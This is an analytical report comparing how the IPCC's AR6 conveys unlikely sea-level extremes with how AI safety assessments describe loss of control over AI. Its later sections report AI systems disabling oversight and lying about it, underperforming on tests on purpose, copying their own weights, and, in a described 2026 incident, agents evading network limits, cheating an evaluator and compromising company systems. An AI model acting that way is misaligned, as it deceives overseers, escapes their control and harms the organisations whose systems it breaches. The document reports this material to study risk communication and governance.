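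- Maryland put its higher projections, which included ice-cliff collapse, in the text below its main table. Its experts feared that readers would otherwise miss the difference in confidence.
- New Jersey combined competing distributions and labelled the upper figures as having, for example, "<17% chance" of being exceeded.

Unlike Maryland, AR6 puts the low-confidence figures in the main tables and charts, beside the likely ranges, because readers can easily overlook figures that appear only in the text. The Summary for Policymakers includes a dashed curve for the high-impact storyline. AR6 also estimates when sea level would pass fixed heights between 0.5 m and 2 m, which suits an engineer who knows how much sea level rise a wall can withstand and wants to know how long it will last.

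### How planners used AR6

The clearest example of AR6's influence comes from the United States, where a federal task force set its highest scenario for global sea-level rise this century at 2.5 m in 2017. The task force lowered it to 2.0 m in 2022 on the basis of AR6. The new figure is a planning scenario, not an upper limit, since AR6's low-confidence projection extends above it.

British planners could not use AR6 so directly. *A framework for physically consistent storylines of UK future mean sea level* (Palmer, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) explains that AR6's local projections stop at 2150, while a nuclear site or a new town may need protection for longer. AR6 also switches between methods after 2100, which causes sudden jumps in the projected rate of rise, a serious flaw for anyone planning when to start work. The UK's planning guidance still used national projections from 2018.

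Kopp and colleagues hoped that later assessments would interpret the likely range correctly and consider much higher rises, but they left open whether AR6's presentation would achieve this. The American revision shows that officials noticed AR6's figures, but it is not evidence that they understood the difference between a percentile and a probability.

### A high-end estimate without a percentile

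A high-end estimate is a figure near the top of what scientists judge physically plausible, for users who can tolerate little risk. About 25 scientists and 10 practitioners attended a workshop to develop one for sea level. *A High-End Estimate of Sea Level Rise for Practitioners* (van de Wal, Nicholls and colleagues, 2022), which resulted from the workshop, gives a rise of 1.3–1.6 m with 5°C of warming by 2100 and 0.7–0.9 m with 2°C.

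For each contribution to sea-level rise, they asked whether scientists understood the processes, could link them to an amount of rise and could explain why that amount was extreme. Where good probability distributions existed, as for glaciers, they took the mean plus two standard deviations. For Greenland under strong warming, they doubled the models' projection, because changes in atmospheric circulation that the models miss might double the ice loss. The table compares their figures for 2100 with the 83rd percentiles of AR6's low-confidence projection.

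| Contribution under strong warming | Van de Wal and colleagues | AR6 |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion of seawater | 0.36 m | 0.36 m |
| Glaciers | 0.27 m | 0.20 m |
| Greenland | 0.29 m | 0.59 m |
| Antarctica | 0.59 m | 0.56 m |
| Water stored on land | 0.04 m | 0.04 m |
| Total | 1.27–1.55 m | 1.60 m |

The upper total is calculated as if every contribution were extreme at once, and the lower one as if they varied independently. Van de Wal and colleagues thought neither case was realistic and suggested that planners choose between the totals according to how much risk they can accept, or take the average. The parts of AR6's estimate add up to more than its total because percentiles cannot be added directly.

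The two upper totals are almost the same, partly by coincidence, because AR6's figure for Greenland is twice as high. Van de Wal and colleagues suspected that an early ice-cliff study had influenced the experts behind AR6's figures.

Van de Wal and colleagues did not give their high-end estimate a percentile, and wrote only that it lies in the tail and is unlikely. This is more honest than a precise probability, but planners still need some reason to stop at 1.6 m and not at 3 m. The paper compares its approach to the UK government's "reasonable worst-case scenario", which excludes events so improbable that preparing for them would waste money. Deciding what to exclude requires at least a rough idea of probability. The IPCC was less willing to exclude higher figures and said that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 m.

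A high-end estimate can also change. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which covers London's flood defences, first used an upper figure of 4.2 m for 2100, including storm surges. In 2009, the planners cut it to 2.7 m because of new research, of which 2 m was the rise in average sea level. They had used the figure to decide which options to keep open rather than how high to build immediately, so the revision did not leave London with defences that were too high. Van de Wal and colleagues warn of a "whiplash effect" when planners have to respond to every new study, and recommend revising the estimate about as often as the IPCC publishes its reports.

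### The UK's five storylines

Palmer and colleagues developed their storylines in consultation with the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England. The agency wanted continuous projections covering several centuries, so that planners could use them for any date, and a few futures that spanned the full range of uncertainty. Each storyline is therefore a single path for sea level up to 2300. From a large set of simulations, the researchers chose the path that best matched a published sea level total and the contributions to it.

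| Storyline | Basis | Rise at UK capital cities by 2300 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Low emissions, bottom of AR6's likely range | About 0.7 m in London, less in Belfast and Edinburgh |
| B | Intermediate emissions, middle of the range | 1.1–1.6 m |
| C | Very high emissions, top of the range | 3.5–4.1 m |
| H1 | High-end estimate by van de Wal and colleagues | 8.2–9.2 m |
| H2 | AR6's low-confidence projection | 16.3–17.0 m |

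The storylines have no probabilities. Their effect on UK sea level depends on where the water comes from as well as how much there is. When Greenland loses ice, its gravity pulls less seawater towards it, so sea level around the UK barely rises. Losing Antarctic ice raises it much more. H2 is worse for the UK than H1 partly because more of its water comes from Antarctica.

Storyline A is also useful because it gives planners a minimum to prepare for, and they can start that work without settling the argument about ice cliffs.

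### An adaptive plan with a trigger

Suppose a city's planners are considering three sea walls. A low wall protects against 1 m of sea-level rise, about the top of AR6's likely range for 2100 under very high emissions. A high wall protects against 2 m. The third option is a low wall with wide foundations and reserved land behind it, so that the city can later raise it to protect against 2 m. If the sea rises more than 1 m while the city has only a low wall, floods cost 500. All costs are in arbitrary units and ignore interest.

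| Plan | Sea stays below 1 m | Sea passes 1 m after enough warning | Sea passes 1 m after too little warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall, rebuilt if necessary | 100 | 250 | 750 |
| High wall now | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Low wall that can be raised | 109 | 169 | 669 |

If the city can count on enough warning, the raisable wall is cheaper than the high wall whether or not the sea passes 1 m, so the planners can reject the high wall without knowing any probabilities. To choose between the two low walls, they only need to know whether the chance of passing 1 m is above 10%, the point at which the average costs are equal. The chance is probably above 10% for a city that expects to stay where it is for centuries. In storyline B, the one closest to countries' current emissions pledges, the sea at London reaches 1 m in 2161. The planners use the high-end figure to decide how wide to make the foundations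 and how much land to reserve.

The plan also needs a trigger, an observation that commits the city to the next step. Suppose raising the wall takes 30 years, including design, financing, winning public support and construction. If the sea rises by 10 mm a year, it will rise by 0.3 m in that time. If the existing wall can withstand a rise of 1 m, the city should start when local sea level has risen by 0.7 m. In general, the trigger should be the rise the wall can withstand minus the rise expected during the lead time.

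### When the warning comes too late

The expected rise during the lead time is the weak point, because the rate can increase after the trigger.

| Rate of rise after 0.7 m | Time until the sea reaches 1 m | Time without enough protection | Trigger that would have been early enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm a year | 30 years | None | 0.7 m |
| 20 mm a year | 15 years | 15 years | 0.4 m |
| 50 mm a year | 6 years | 24 years | None, even if work began before any rise |

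The fastest rate is roughly the peak for UK capitals in storyline H1. That peak comes after 2150, so it would threaten a later raising of the wall more than the first.

Planners may not be able to tell from a tide gauge which future London is in. Sea-level rise there reaches 1 m around the end of this century in storyline C, earlier than in H1 or H2. In H1, the rise is relatively slow for the first half of the century and then accelerates as Antarctica loses ice, so a planner who watched only the height of the sea could find the early decades reassuring.

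Setting the trigger at 0.4 m would give more warning but also cause false alarms. Even in storyline A, where the sea at London rises only about 0.7 m by 2300, the rise passes 0.5 m in 2166. The city would have raised a wall that was already high enough for at least the next century.

Watching the ice might work better, since Antarctic ice shelves should break up before the sea rises fastest. The planners could start design work if the shelf in front of Thwaites Glacier broke up and the glacier sped up, and begin construction if the glacier kept retreating. Palmer and colleagues call for research into such early-warning indicators. But van de Wal and colleagues could not produce a high-end estimate for 2150, because nobody knows when the large shelves will break up or how quickly the ice behind them will then be lost. For the same reason, the city can't be sure of getting 30 years' warning.

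The city can also shorten its lead time. If it completes the design, permits and financing in advance and can then raise the wall in 15 years, a trigger at 0.7 m is early enough for a rise of 20 mm a year. Anyone who proposes triggers for AI also has to compare how much warning a trigger gives with how long the response takes.

Some projects leave little room for this. Storm-surge barriers take a long time to plan and build, and a nuclear power station is hard to move once it is running. If the planners in the example expected any rise past 1 m to come too quickly for the city to respond, the high wall would be cheaper on average once the chance of such a rise exceeded about 13%. They would then have to judge whether the chance was closer to 1% or 20%, which they could not do from AR6's low-confidence projection.

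## How readers understand statements about unlikely disasters

Coastal planners can ask a scientist what a percentile means, but most other people who encounter the IPCC's findings, including ministers, journalists and voters, decide how worried to be from a sentence or two in ordinary words. Psychologists have run experiments on how people interpret such sentences.

### Worse outcomes sound more probable

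The severity effect is the tendency to read the same verbal term as a higher probability when the outcome is worse. Adam Harris and Adam Corner demonstrated it for environmental risks in 2011. In one such scenario, readers learn that a rise in sea level around an island is "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". Those who learn that the rise would make the island disappear take the phrase to mean a higher probability than those who learn that high cliffs protect it. The rise is the same in both versions, so beliefs about how often such rises happen can't explain the difference.

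One explanation is that people err on the high side because underestimating the chance of losing an island is worse than overestimating it. If they then multiply that raised probability by the loss, they count the severity twice. For example, an outcome with a 5% chance and a loss of 200 units has an expected loss of 10 units, but a reader who raises the chance to 10% because the loss is so large will arrive at 20.

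People who issue warnings can make the same adjustment. In experiments with 363 weather forecasters and scientists in Southeast Asia, participants tended to put severe impacts in a higher likelihood category than minor ones with the same stated probability. In the main experiment, the effect was clear in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in Malaysia or the Philippines. An IPCC author describing an ice-sheet collapse might also choose a higher likelihood term than the probability warrants, and readers might then adjust it upward again.

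Probabilities can also rise as people pass them on. *Subjective Probability Increases Across Communication Chains* (Harris, Kau and Liefgreen, 2024) reports four studies with chains of five to seven groups. People at each stage turned a previous participant's word into a number, or the number into a word, and the probability tended to rise along the chain. It rose for severe, harmless and even welcome events, so severity can't be the whole cause. Harris and colleagues think it rises because communicating about an event usually directs attention to the possibility that it will happen. A finding about sea level passes through a similar chain, from an IPCC chapter to a summary to a news article, although a journalist can avoid relying on the summary by checking the chapter.

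### "Unlikely" directs attention to the event not happening

Since the 1990s, Karl Halvor Teigen and other psychologists have distinguished positive from negative terms for the same probability. "There is a chance of flooding" makes people think of reasons a flood might come, while "flooding is unlikely" makes them think of reasons it won't. The IPCC uses negative terms for the bottom third of its likelihood scale, where it puts most disasters it can assess.

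*Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust* (Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota, 2020) compared the IPCC's terms with positive ones such as "a small probability". In two experiments, each with 100 American online workers, participants rated how well a prediction fitted a reason for or against the outcome. In one example, the prediction was that a landslide was "unlikely" and the reason was the steepness of the slope. Participants rated the IPCC's terms as a better fit than the positive terms for reasons against the outcome, and a worse fit for reasons in favour of it.

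Another 196 Americans and 198 British students estimated the probabilities in climate statements, including one about a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation this century. They gave similar estimates for "unlikely" and "a small probability". The severity effect and the effect of negative wording therefore need not cancel out, and a reader could overestimate the chance of a collapse while still thinking mainly about why it won't happen.

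Juanchich and colleagues then tested whether wording changes decisions. In a computer game, 55 participants at a university played landslide experts who decided 48 times whether to evacuate an area. They gained 20 points for a correct evacuation, lost 5 for a needless one and 50 for staying when a landslide struck. Each player saw both kinds of wording.

| Share of all decisions | Negative terms ("unlikely") | Positive terms ("a small probability") |
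|---|---|---|
| Stayed, and a landslide struck | 11% | 6% |
| Evacuated needlessly | 17% | 31% |
| Wrong in either way | 28% | 37% |

Players made more mistakes with the positive terms but scored more points, because they avoided more of the mistakes that lost the most points. This result depends on the scoring, which made evacuating worthwhile whenever the chance of a landslide was above about 7%. Per 100 decisions, the positive terms prevented about 5 missed landslides and caused about 14 extra evacuations. Each missed landslide prevented was worth 70 points (the 50 not lost plus the 20 gained). If players had made the same decisions but lost more than about 25 points for each needless evacuation, they would have scored better with the negative terms. More caution improves results only when precautions do little harm compared with the disaster.

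The players found the negative terms more useful for making decisions. But when they imagined a community that had stayed put and suffered many casualties, they blamed the forecaster more and trusted them less if the forecast had used negative terms. Any organization that calls a catastrophe unlikely risks the same blame and loss of trust if the catastrophe happens.

### What readers infer about the science

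Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, ran eight more experiments with 4,150 participants in total. One compared four phrases among 301 UK residents, about 75 for each phrase. Two of the phrases came from the IPCC, which had introduced "low likelihood" in AR6 and used it there even more often than "unlikely".

| Phrase | Average probability given | Chose a reason why a flood would not happen | Chose a sea-level rise outside the projected range | Thought the speaker disagreed with other scientists |
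|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely | 19% | 91% | 61% | 53% |
| The likelihood is low | 18% | 86% | 40% | 35% |
| There is a small probability | 15% | 43% | 21% | 26% |
| There is a small possibility | 15% | 21% | 23% | 22% |

People read "the likelihood is low" much as they read "unlikely", even though it contains no "un-" or "not". The experiment did not test the label "low-likelihood, high-impact outcome", but people probably read it in much the same way.

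The column on sea-level rise comes from a task in which participants looked at a graph of projections and picked an amount to complete a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the sea level will rise...". Most people given "unlikely" picked an amount beyond anything on the graph. In a second experiment with 481 people, the graph showed how many models had projected each amount, and 60% of those given "unlikely" still picked an amount that no model had projected, compared with 11% for "a small possibility". Most participants could read the graph correctly. They seem to use "unlikely" for outcomes with no scientific support, whereas IPCC authors use it for outcomes with weak support.

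Wording also changed how much agreement readers saw among scientists. In an experiment with 802 people in the UK, participants read one of four statements from the IPCC about warming of 3°C and estimated how many of 100 climate scientists would agree. The average was 42 for "unlikely", 59 for "a small probability" and 62 for "a 10–33% probability". Rephrasing the statement as "it is likely that global warming will not reach 3°C" did not raise the average estimate, which was 40. Participants were about equally concerned whichever version they read.

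In the last experiment, which had 872 participants, people did express more concern when an outcome was described as having "a small probability" than when it was called "unlikely". "Unlikely" also clearly made scientists seem more divided when the projected warming was lower than people expected, but this effect faded when the warming was higher. A catastrophe is nearly always more severe than readers expect, so this evidence may not apply to the gravest outcomes.

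Juanchich and colleagues recommend positive terms for improbable outcomes that have good evidence behind them. The 2020 paper acknowledged that positive terms are not neutral either, and suggested combining them with negative ones, for example by calling a 2 m rise in sea level unlikely and adding that it has a small probability. The combined wording is clumsy, but it suits a body meant to inform governments without steering them.

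None of this wording helps when nobody knows the probability. "A small probability" might draw more attention to the danger than "low likelihood", but it still asserts that the probability is small, so the objection that the scientists in Paris raised to "low likelihood" applies equally to it.

### Trust in scientists who give a worst case

In 2019, Lauren Howe and colleagues tested whether scientists lose trust by admitting uncertainty. They showed a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults a prediction about sea level over the next 100 years. According to Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019), some participants read only that the sea would rise about 4 feet (1.2 m). Others also read a worst case of 7 feet (2.1 m), and a third group read the worst case and a best case of 1 foot (0.3 m).

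Giving both ends of the range raised the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points compared with the single estimate, while giving only the worst case did not raise trust.

Half of the participants also read that storm surges could worsen the damage unpredictably, so nobody could measure its full extent. This removed the benefit of giving a range. The share with high trust was 4.9 percentage points lower than among people who read only the single estimate. The results did not depend on education or political party.

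In *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, her own account of the study, Howe concluded that "too much uncertainty backfires". That may be too general, because besides admitting ignorance, the statement about storm surges introduced a second hazard and explained that storms would carry seawater further inland. Some readers may have reacted to the extra bad news or the longer message. To separate these effects from the effect of uncertainty, researchers would need to test a version that described storm surges but stated limits on the damage they could do.

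People trusted the "as much as 7 feet" message most, but the IPCC could not honestly have used such a message for a worst case, because it sounds like an upper limit and AR6 gave no upper limit for sea level. AR6 combines both parts of Howe's experiment by giving a range that readers may find reassuringly precise and warning that poorly understood processes could take the sea beyond it. If the experiment is a guide, the warning slightly reduces trust now, but that is better than the larger loss that would follow if the sea passed a limit scientists had presented as firm.

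### "Cannot be ruled out" and storylines

The IPCC used "cannot be ruled out" for a sea-level rise approaching 2 m by 2100. Psychologists have published little, if anything, that tests this phrase. The closest research concerns "possible". Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes*, note that people tend to associate both "possible" and "unlikely" with extreme amounts, and to overestimate how probable those amounts are. When participants in their own experiments simply predicted one of a set of outcomes, most chose the most frequent one. The focus on extremes therefore seems to come from the words rather than from a general preference for extremes.

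"Cannot be ruled out" probably works more like "possible" than like "unlikely", despite its "not". People would naturally finish the sentence "A collapse cannot be ruled out, because..." with a reason why a collapse might happen, such as that the models leave out meltwater. If so, the phrase would draw attention to the danger without indicating how likely it is. One reader could take it to mean one in a million and another one in five without either misreading it.

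There is also a lack of experiments that give some readers a storyline and others a probability for the same disaster. *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures* (2025), a review of reviews of research on communicating risk, found that most of those reviews came from health research. Patients told about a drug's side effects usually get a frequency from trials, but no such frequency is available for an ice-sheet collapse.

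Detailed descriptions of disasters call for caution because each added detail makes an event less probable but can make it easier to imagine. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of students for the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and another group for the probability of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The students gave the earthquake version the higher probability, although every flood it describes is also a flood in North America.

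The IPCC's storyline of how Antarctic ice could collapse runs from broken shelves to exposed cliffs to retreat into deeper basins. These details may persuade readers that a collapse is more probable than they would have thought from a bare statement that it could happen. Leaving out the probability doesn't prevent this, because readers can guess their own.

### What researchers have measured for AI

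Research on AI has instead examined whether hearing about catastrophe changes people's minds. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard University based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote about extinction from superhuman AI. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies that danger. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after.

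About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. In each survey, these 89 estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. They chose among seven ranges, and the median answer moved from 40–60% to 60–80%. Taking the midpoint of each range, the median rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the change because the median could only jump from one midpoint to another. The mean, calculated from the same midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

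| Previous familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' views changed the most, and their confidence in their answers also rose the most. The figure for experts comes from only two people. No comparison group heard a different talk or none, and some participants may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title also differ from the general public. Before the talk, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 national poll of American voters.

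The survey was also poorly suited to low probabilities. Its lowest range was "under 5%", labelled "very unlikely or impossible", so someone whose estimate fell from 4% to one in a million would have appeared not to change their answer. For an outcome as bad as extinction, that difference could greatly affect how much prevention is worth.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) tested the common objection that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from problems such as biased algorithms. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Throughout the experiments,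 people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiment is better evidence than the Harvard survey because they assigned the headlines at random and had many more participants. It weakens one argument against publishing assessments of AI catastrophe. But people who say in a survey that they worry about two problems may still have to choose between them when there is one budget. The experiment also tested headlines, which are much shorter and blunter than an assessment.

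Neither study can show how an assessment should word its findings, because Kestin and Soares asked the same question twice, and Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the headlines but not how they expressed probability. A direct test would give randomly chosen groups the same finding about loss of control in different forms: "unlikely", "a small probability", "cannot be ruled out", an explicit statement that nobody has assessed the probability, and a storyline. Researchers could ask each group how probable the outcome is, what precautions they would support and how well scientists understand it. The results for sea level might not apply to AI, because the effect of wording depends on what readers already expect, and expectations about AI differ far more widely.

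## How current assessments describe loss of control over AI

The closest equivalent of an IPCC assessment for AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. World leaders mandated it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The second and newest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), reviews research published before December 2025. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Like the IPCC's assessments, the report summarises existing research and recommends no policies. Governments did not approve a summary line by line, as they do for the IPCC. Their nominees gave technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content.

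### What counts as loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They examine only active loss, in which AI systems undermine human control. They leave out passive loss, in which people come to depend on AI for so many decisions that they lose control in practice without any system resisting them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both, and adds that people could deliberately release AI systems that act on their own.

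*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists several other definitions. Some require only that human oversight fails, while others require that an AI system works against it. Most concern control over the AI itself rather than over things that people ultimately care about, such as a reliable supply of food.

These differences affect any estimate of probability. The chance of active or passive loss of control cannot be lower than the chance of active loss alone, so two experts who disagree only about the definition could give very different numbers.

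### The evidence for and against

According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control would require AI systems that can undermine control, tend to use those capabilities harmfully, and operate in a setting that gives them the opportunity.

Much of the evidence on capabilities comes from laboratories. When researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. Other models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would restrict the models' use. In at least one study, a model copied what researchers had described as its own code and weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) to a new server. Leading models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

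One experiment shows how a harmful tendency could arise by accident. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned a different goal from the intended one, and nothing in its training had revealed the difference. Early evidence suggests that more capable systems are better at finding behaviour that training rewards by mistake.

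Opportunity depends on what people connect an AI system to and what they permit it to do. A system with access to cloud computing could try to copy itself, whereas a customer-service chatbot has no obvious way to do so.

However, Bengio and colleagues stress that models in these experiments typically failed in basic ways or were caught. No system had combined the capabilities needed for loss of control over a long period in the real world. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but they lost track of longer ones. The report concludes that current systems lack the capabilities to cause loss of control.

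In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models could complete tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. METR counts a task length as within reach if the model succeeds half the time, a lower standard than the earlier report's "reliably", so the two figures are not directly comparable. Even so, the earlier report's judgement that long-term autonomous operation was "not yet feasible" had much less support by the end of the year. An assessment that rests on what AI systems cannot yet do may need revising within months, whereas an assessment of ice sheets can stay useful for most of a decade.

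### What the report tells readers about likelihood

Bengio and colleagues give no probability for loss of control and report that expert opinion varies greatly. Some experts find it implausible because they think AI will never have the necessary capabilities, or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others consider even human extinction plausible. The report attributes the disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will behave and how people will deploy it. It describes loss of control as a risk with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity", which is very close to the part of the IPCC's definition that covers outcomes whose probability is not well known.

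In the first edition, from January 2025, some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and some saw a "modest-likelihood risk" that deserved attention because of its severity, as quoted in e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*. The summary of the 2026 section has only two groups: experts who find it implausible and experts who find it likely enough to merit attention. The second group could include both someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 60%. Readers can't tell whether the experts who had called it likely changed their minds or two groups were merged to save space.

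### Comparison with AR6's methods

The table compares AR6 with the 2026 report's section on loss of control.

| | AR6 | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | A defined verbal scale, normally reserved for findings with high confidence | Terms such as "implausible" and "sufficiently likely", without definitions |
| Support for findings | Five levels of confidence | A description of the evidence and its gaps, without ratings |
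| How the outcome could unfold | Storylines for high warming and ice-sheet collapse | Three necessary factors, but no sequence of events |
| Figures with weak support | Low-confidence projections of sea level | None |
| Consequences | Changes that would very likely follow an Atlantic collapse | A range of severity that extends to human extinction |
| Conflicting views | An envelope around competing projections | Both sides' reasons, but not their numbers |

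The lack of a storyline is surprising because the report includes scenarios elsewhere. Its chapter on capabilities presents four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), ranging from stagnation to faster progress. These describe what AI might be able to do but not what harm might follow, as if a climate report had scenarios for warming but none for how the ice sheets might respond.

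The three factors resemble the IPCC's list of conditions for a climate sensitivity above 5°C, but Bengio and colleagues don't estimate how likely theirs are. Others have estimated likelihoods, including the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who assigned a probability to each condition in a similar chain and multiplied them. The report acknowledges that researchers have not yet worked out in enough detail how loss of control could happen. They also don't know at what level of capability it would become likely enough to justify mandatory precautions, which makes it hard to choose a trigger for those precautions like the ones used for raising a sea wall.

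The IPCC's conditional statement about the Atlantic circulation would be the hardest of its methods to copy, because nobody can simulate a loss of control over AI the way scientists can simulate a collapse of the circulation. Experts are uncertain about both whether people will lose control of AI and how bad that would be.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly set up the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel (2026) published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, in July 2026. It warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and people's ability to manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It also found that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. On the report's web page, the panel says its central warning is that safeguards are failing to keep pace with capabilities.

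Bengio, who also co-chairs this panel, said when the report came out that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Like the IPCC's "cannot be ruled out", this gives readers little idea of how likely the harm is.

The panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. Its members affirmed that they broadly agree with the report, and none had to endorse every point. But the executive summary doesn't indicate how much they disagree about catastrophe.

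The panel was more careful in its September 2026 brief on a real incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together outside the laboratory. These correspond to the three factors in the International AI Safety Report, which in February had drawn mainly on laboratory evidence.

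For the brief, the panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This definition does not require that control be difficult to regain, so the OpenAI incident could count as a limited loss of control. The incident clearly falls short of the Safety Report's definition because people stopped it.

The panel stated that it had not estimated the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, and that it did not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems would stay controllable. AR6 lacked a similar statement about the Atlantic circulation.

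Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the brief presents a company's failures as a technical mystery and neglects legal liability. The panel acknowledged that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, and called this the immediate lesson. But the criticism matters for any description of how control might be lost, because an account that begins with a misaligned goal and ends with an escape can easily leave out the managers who decided how much access the system had and who would monitor it.

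### The UK's reasonable worst case

The UK government plans for emergencies using reasonable worst-case scenarios, which van de Wal and colleagues compared with their high-end estimate of sea-level rise. Officials describe a severe but plausible version of each risk, then rank each one by likelihood and impact. They publish the results in the National Risk Register, which is based on the more detailed National Security Risk Assessment.

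*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that this system leaves little room for loss of control. The assessment requires an estimate of likelihood and excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of occurring in a year. It also treats AI mainly as a chronic risk (a long-term pressure) rather than as a possible cause of a sudden emergency.

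The minimum likelihood would probably not exclude AI catastrophe by itself. A 5% chance spread evenly over a century is about 0.05% a year, or 50 times the minimum, and even a 0.1% chance over a century would just reach it. The two-year horizon is a greater obstacle, because a government could keep believing for years that a disaster was just over two years away.

Ranking a risk highly doesn't guarantee good preparation. Mengesha and colleagues point out that pandemic influenza topped the UK's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations did not allow for a disease that, like COVID-19, spreads through people without symptoms. An official review later recommended planning for a wider range of scenarios.

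### How far apart the estimates are

Published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe range from near 0% to near 100%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) summarises the answers from a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives two of the most extreme individual estimates.

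| Source of the estimate | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | "Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" caused by future AI advances | Median 5%, mean 16.2%, middle 90% of answers from 0% to 70% |
| Forecasting tournament, results published in 2023 | Existential risk from AI | Roughly a tenfold difference between skilled forecasters and subject experts |
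| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 99% |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | Effectively zero |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher, November 2026 | AI takeover within three years | "High risk" |

The question the researchers answered set no date by which the outcome had to occur and covered every way AI could cause it, including deliberate misuse, so their answers are not estimates of loss of control. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers.

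The two groups in the forecasting tournament were superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events, and experts on the risks in question. Probabilities that differ tenfold, such as 3% and 0.3%, could justify very different spending, even though both count as low on the IPCC's scale. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later supplied forecasts for the 2026 Safety Report, but these were about AI's capabilities, not catastrophe.

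Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, November 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. "High risk" need not mean that he considers a takeover more likely than not. People call a 10% chance of a plane crash a high risk because a crash is so bad. A takeover in the third year would fall outside the UK's two-year horizon.

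Field surveyed 111 experts, about a tenth of those he contacted, to find out why they disagree. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that people can always turn it off. The other saw future AI as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself. About 77% of all respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also thought people generally overstate those risks.

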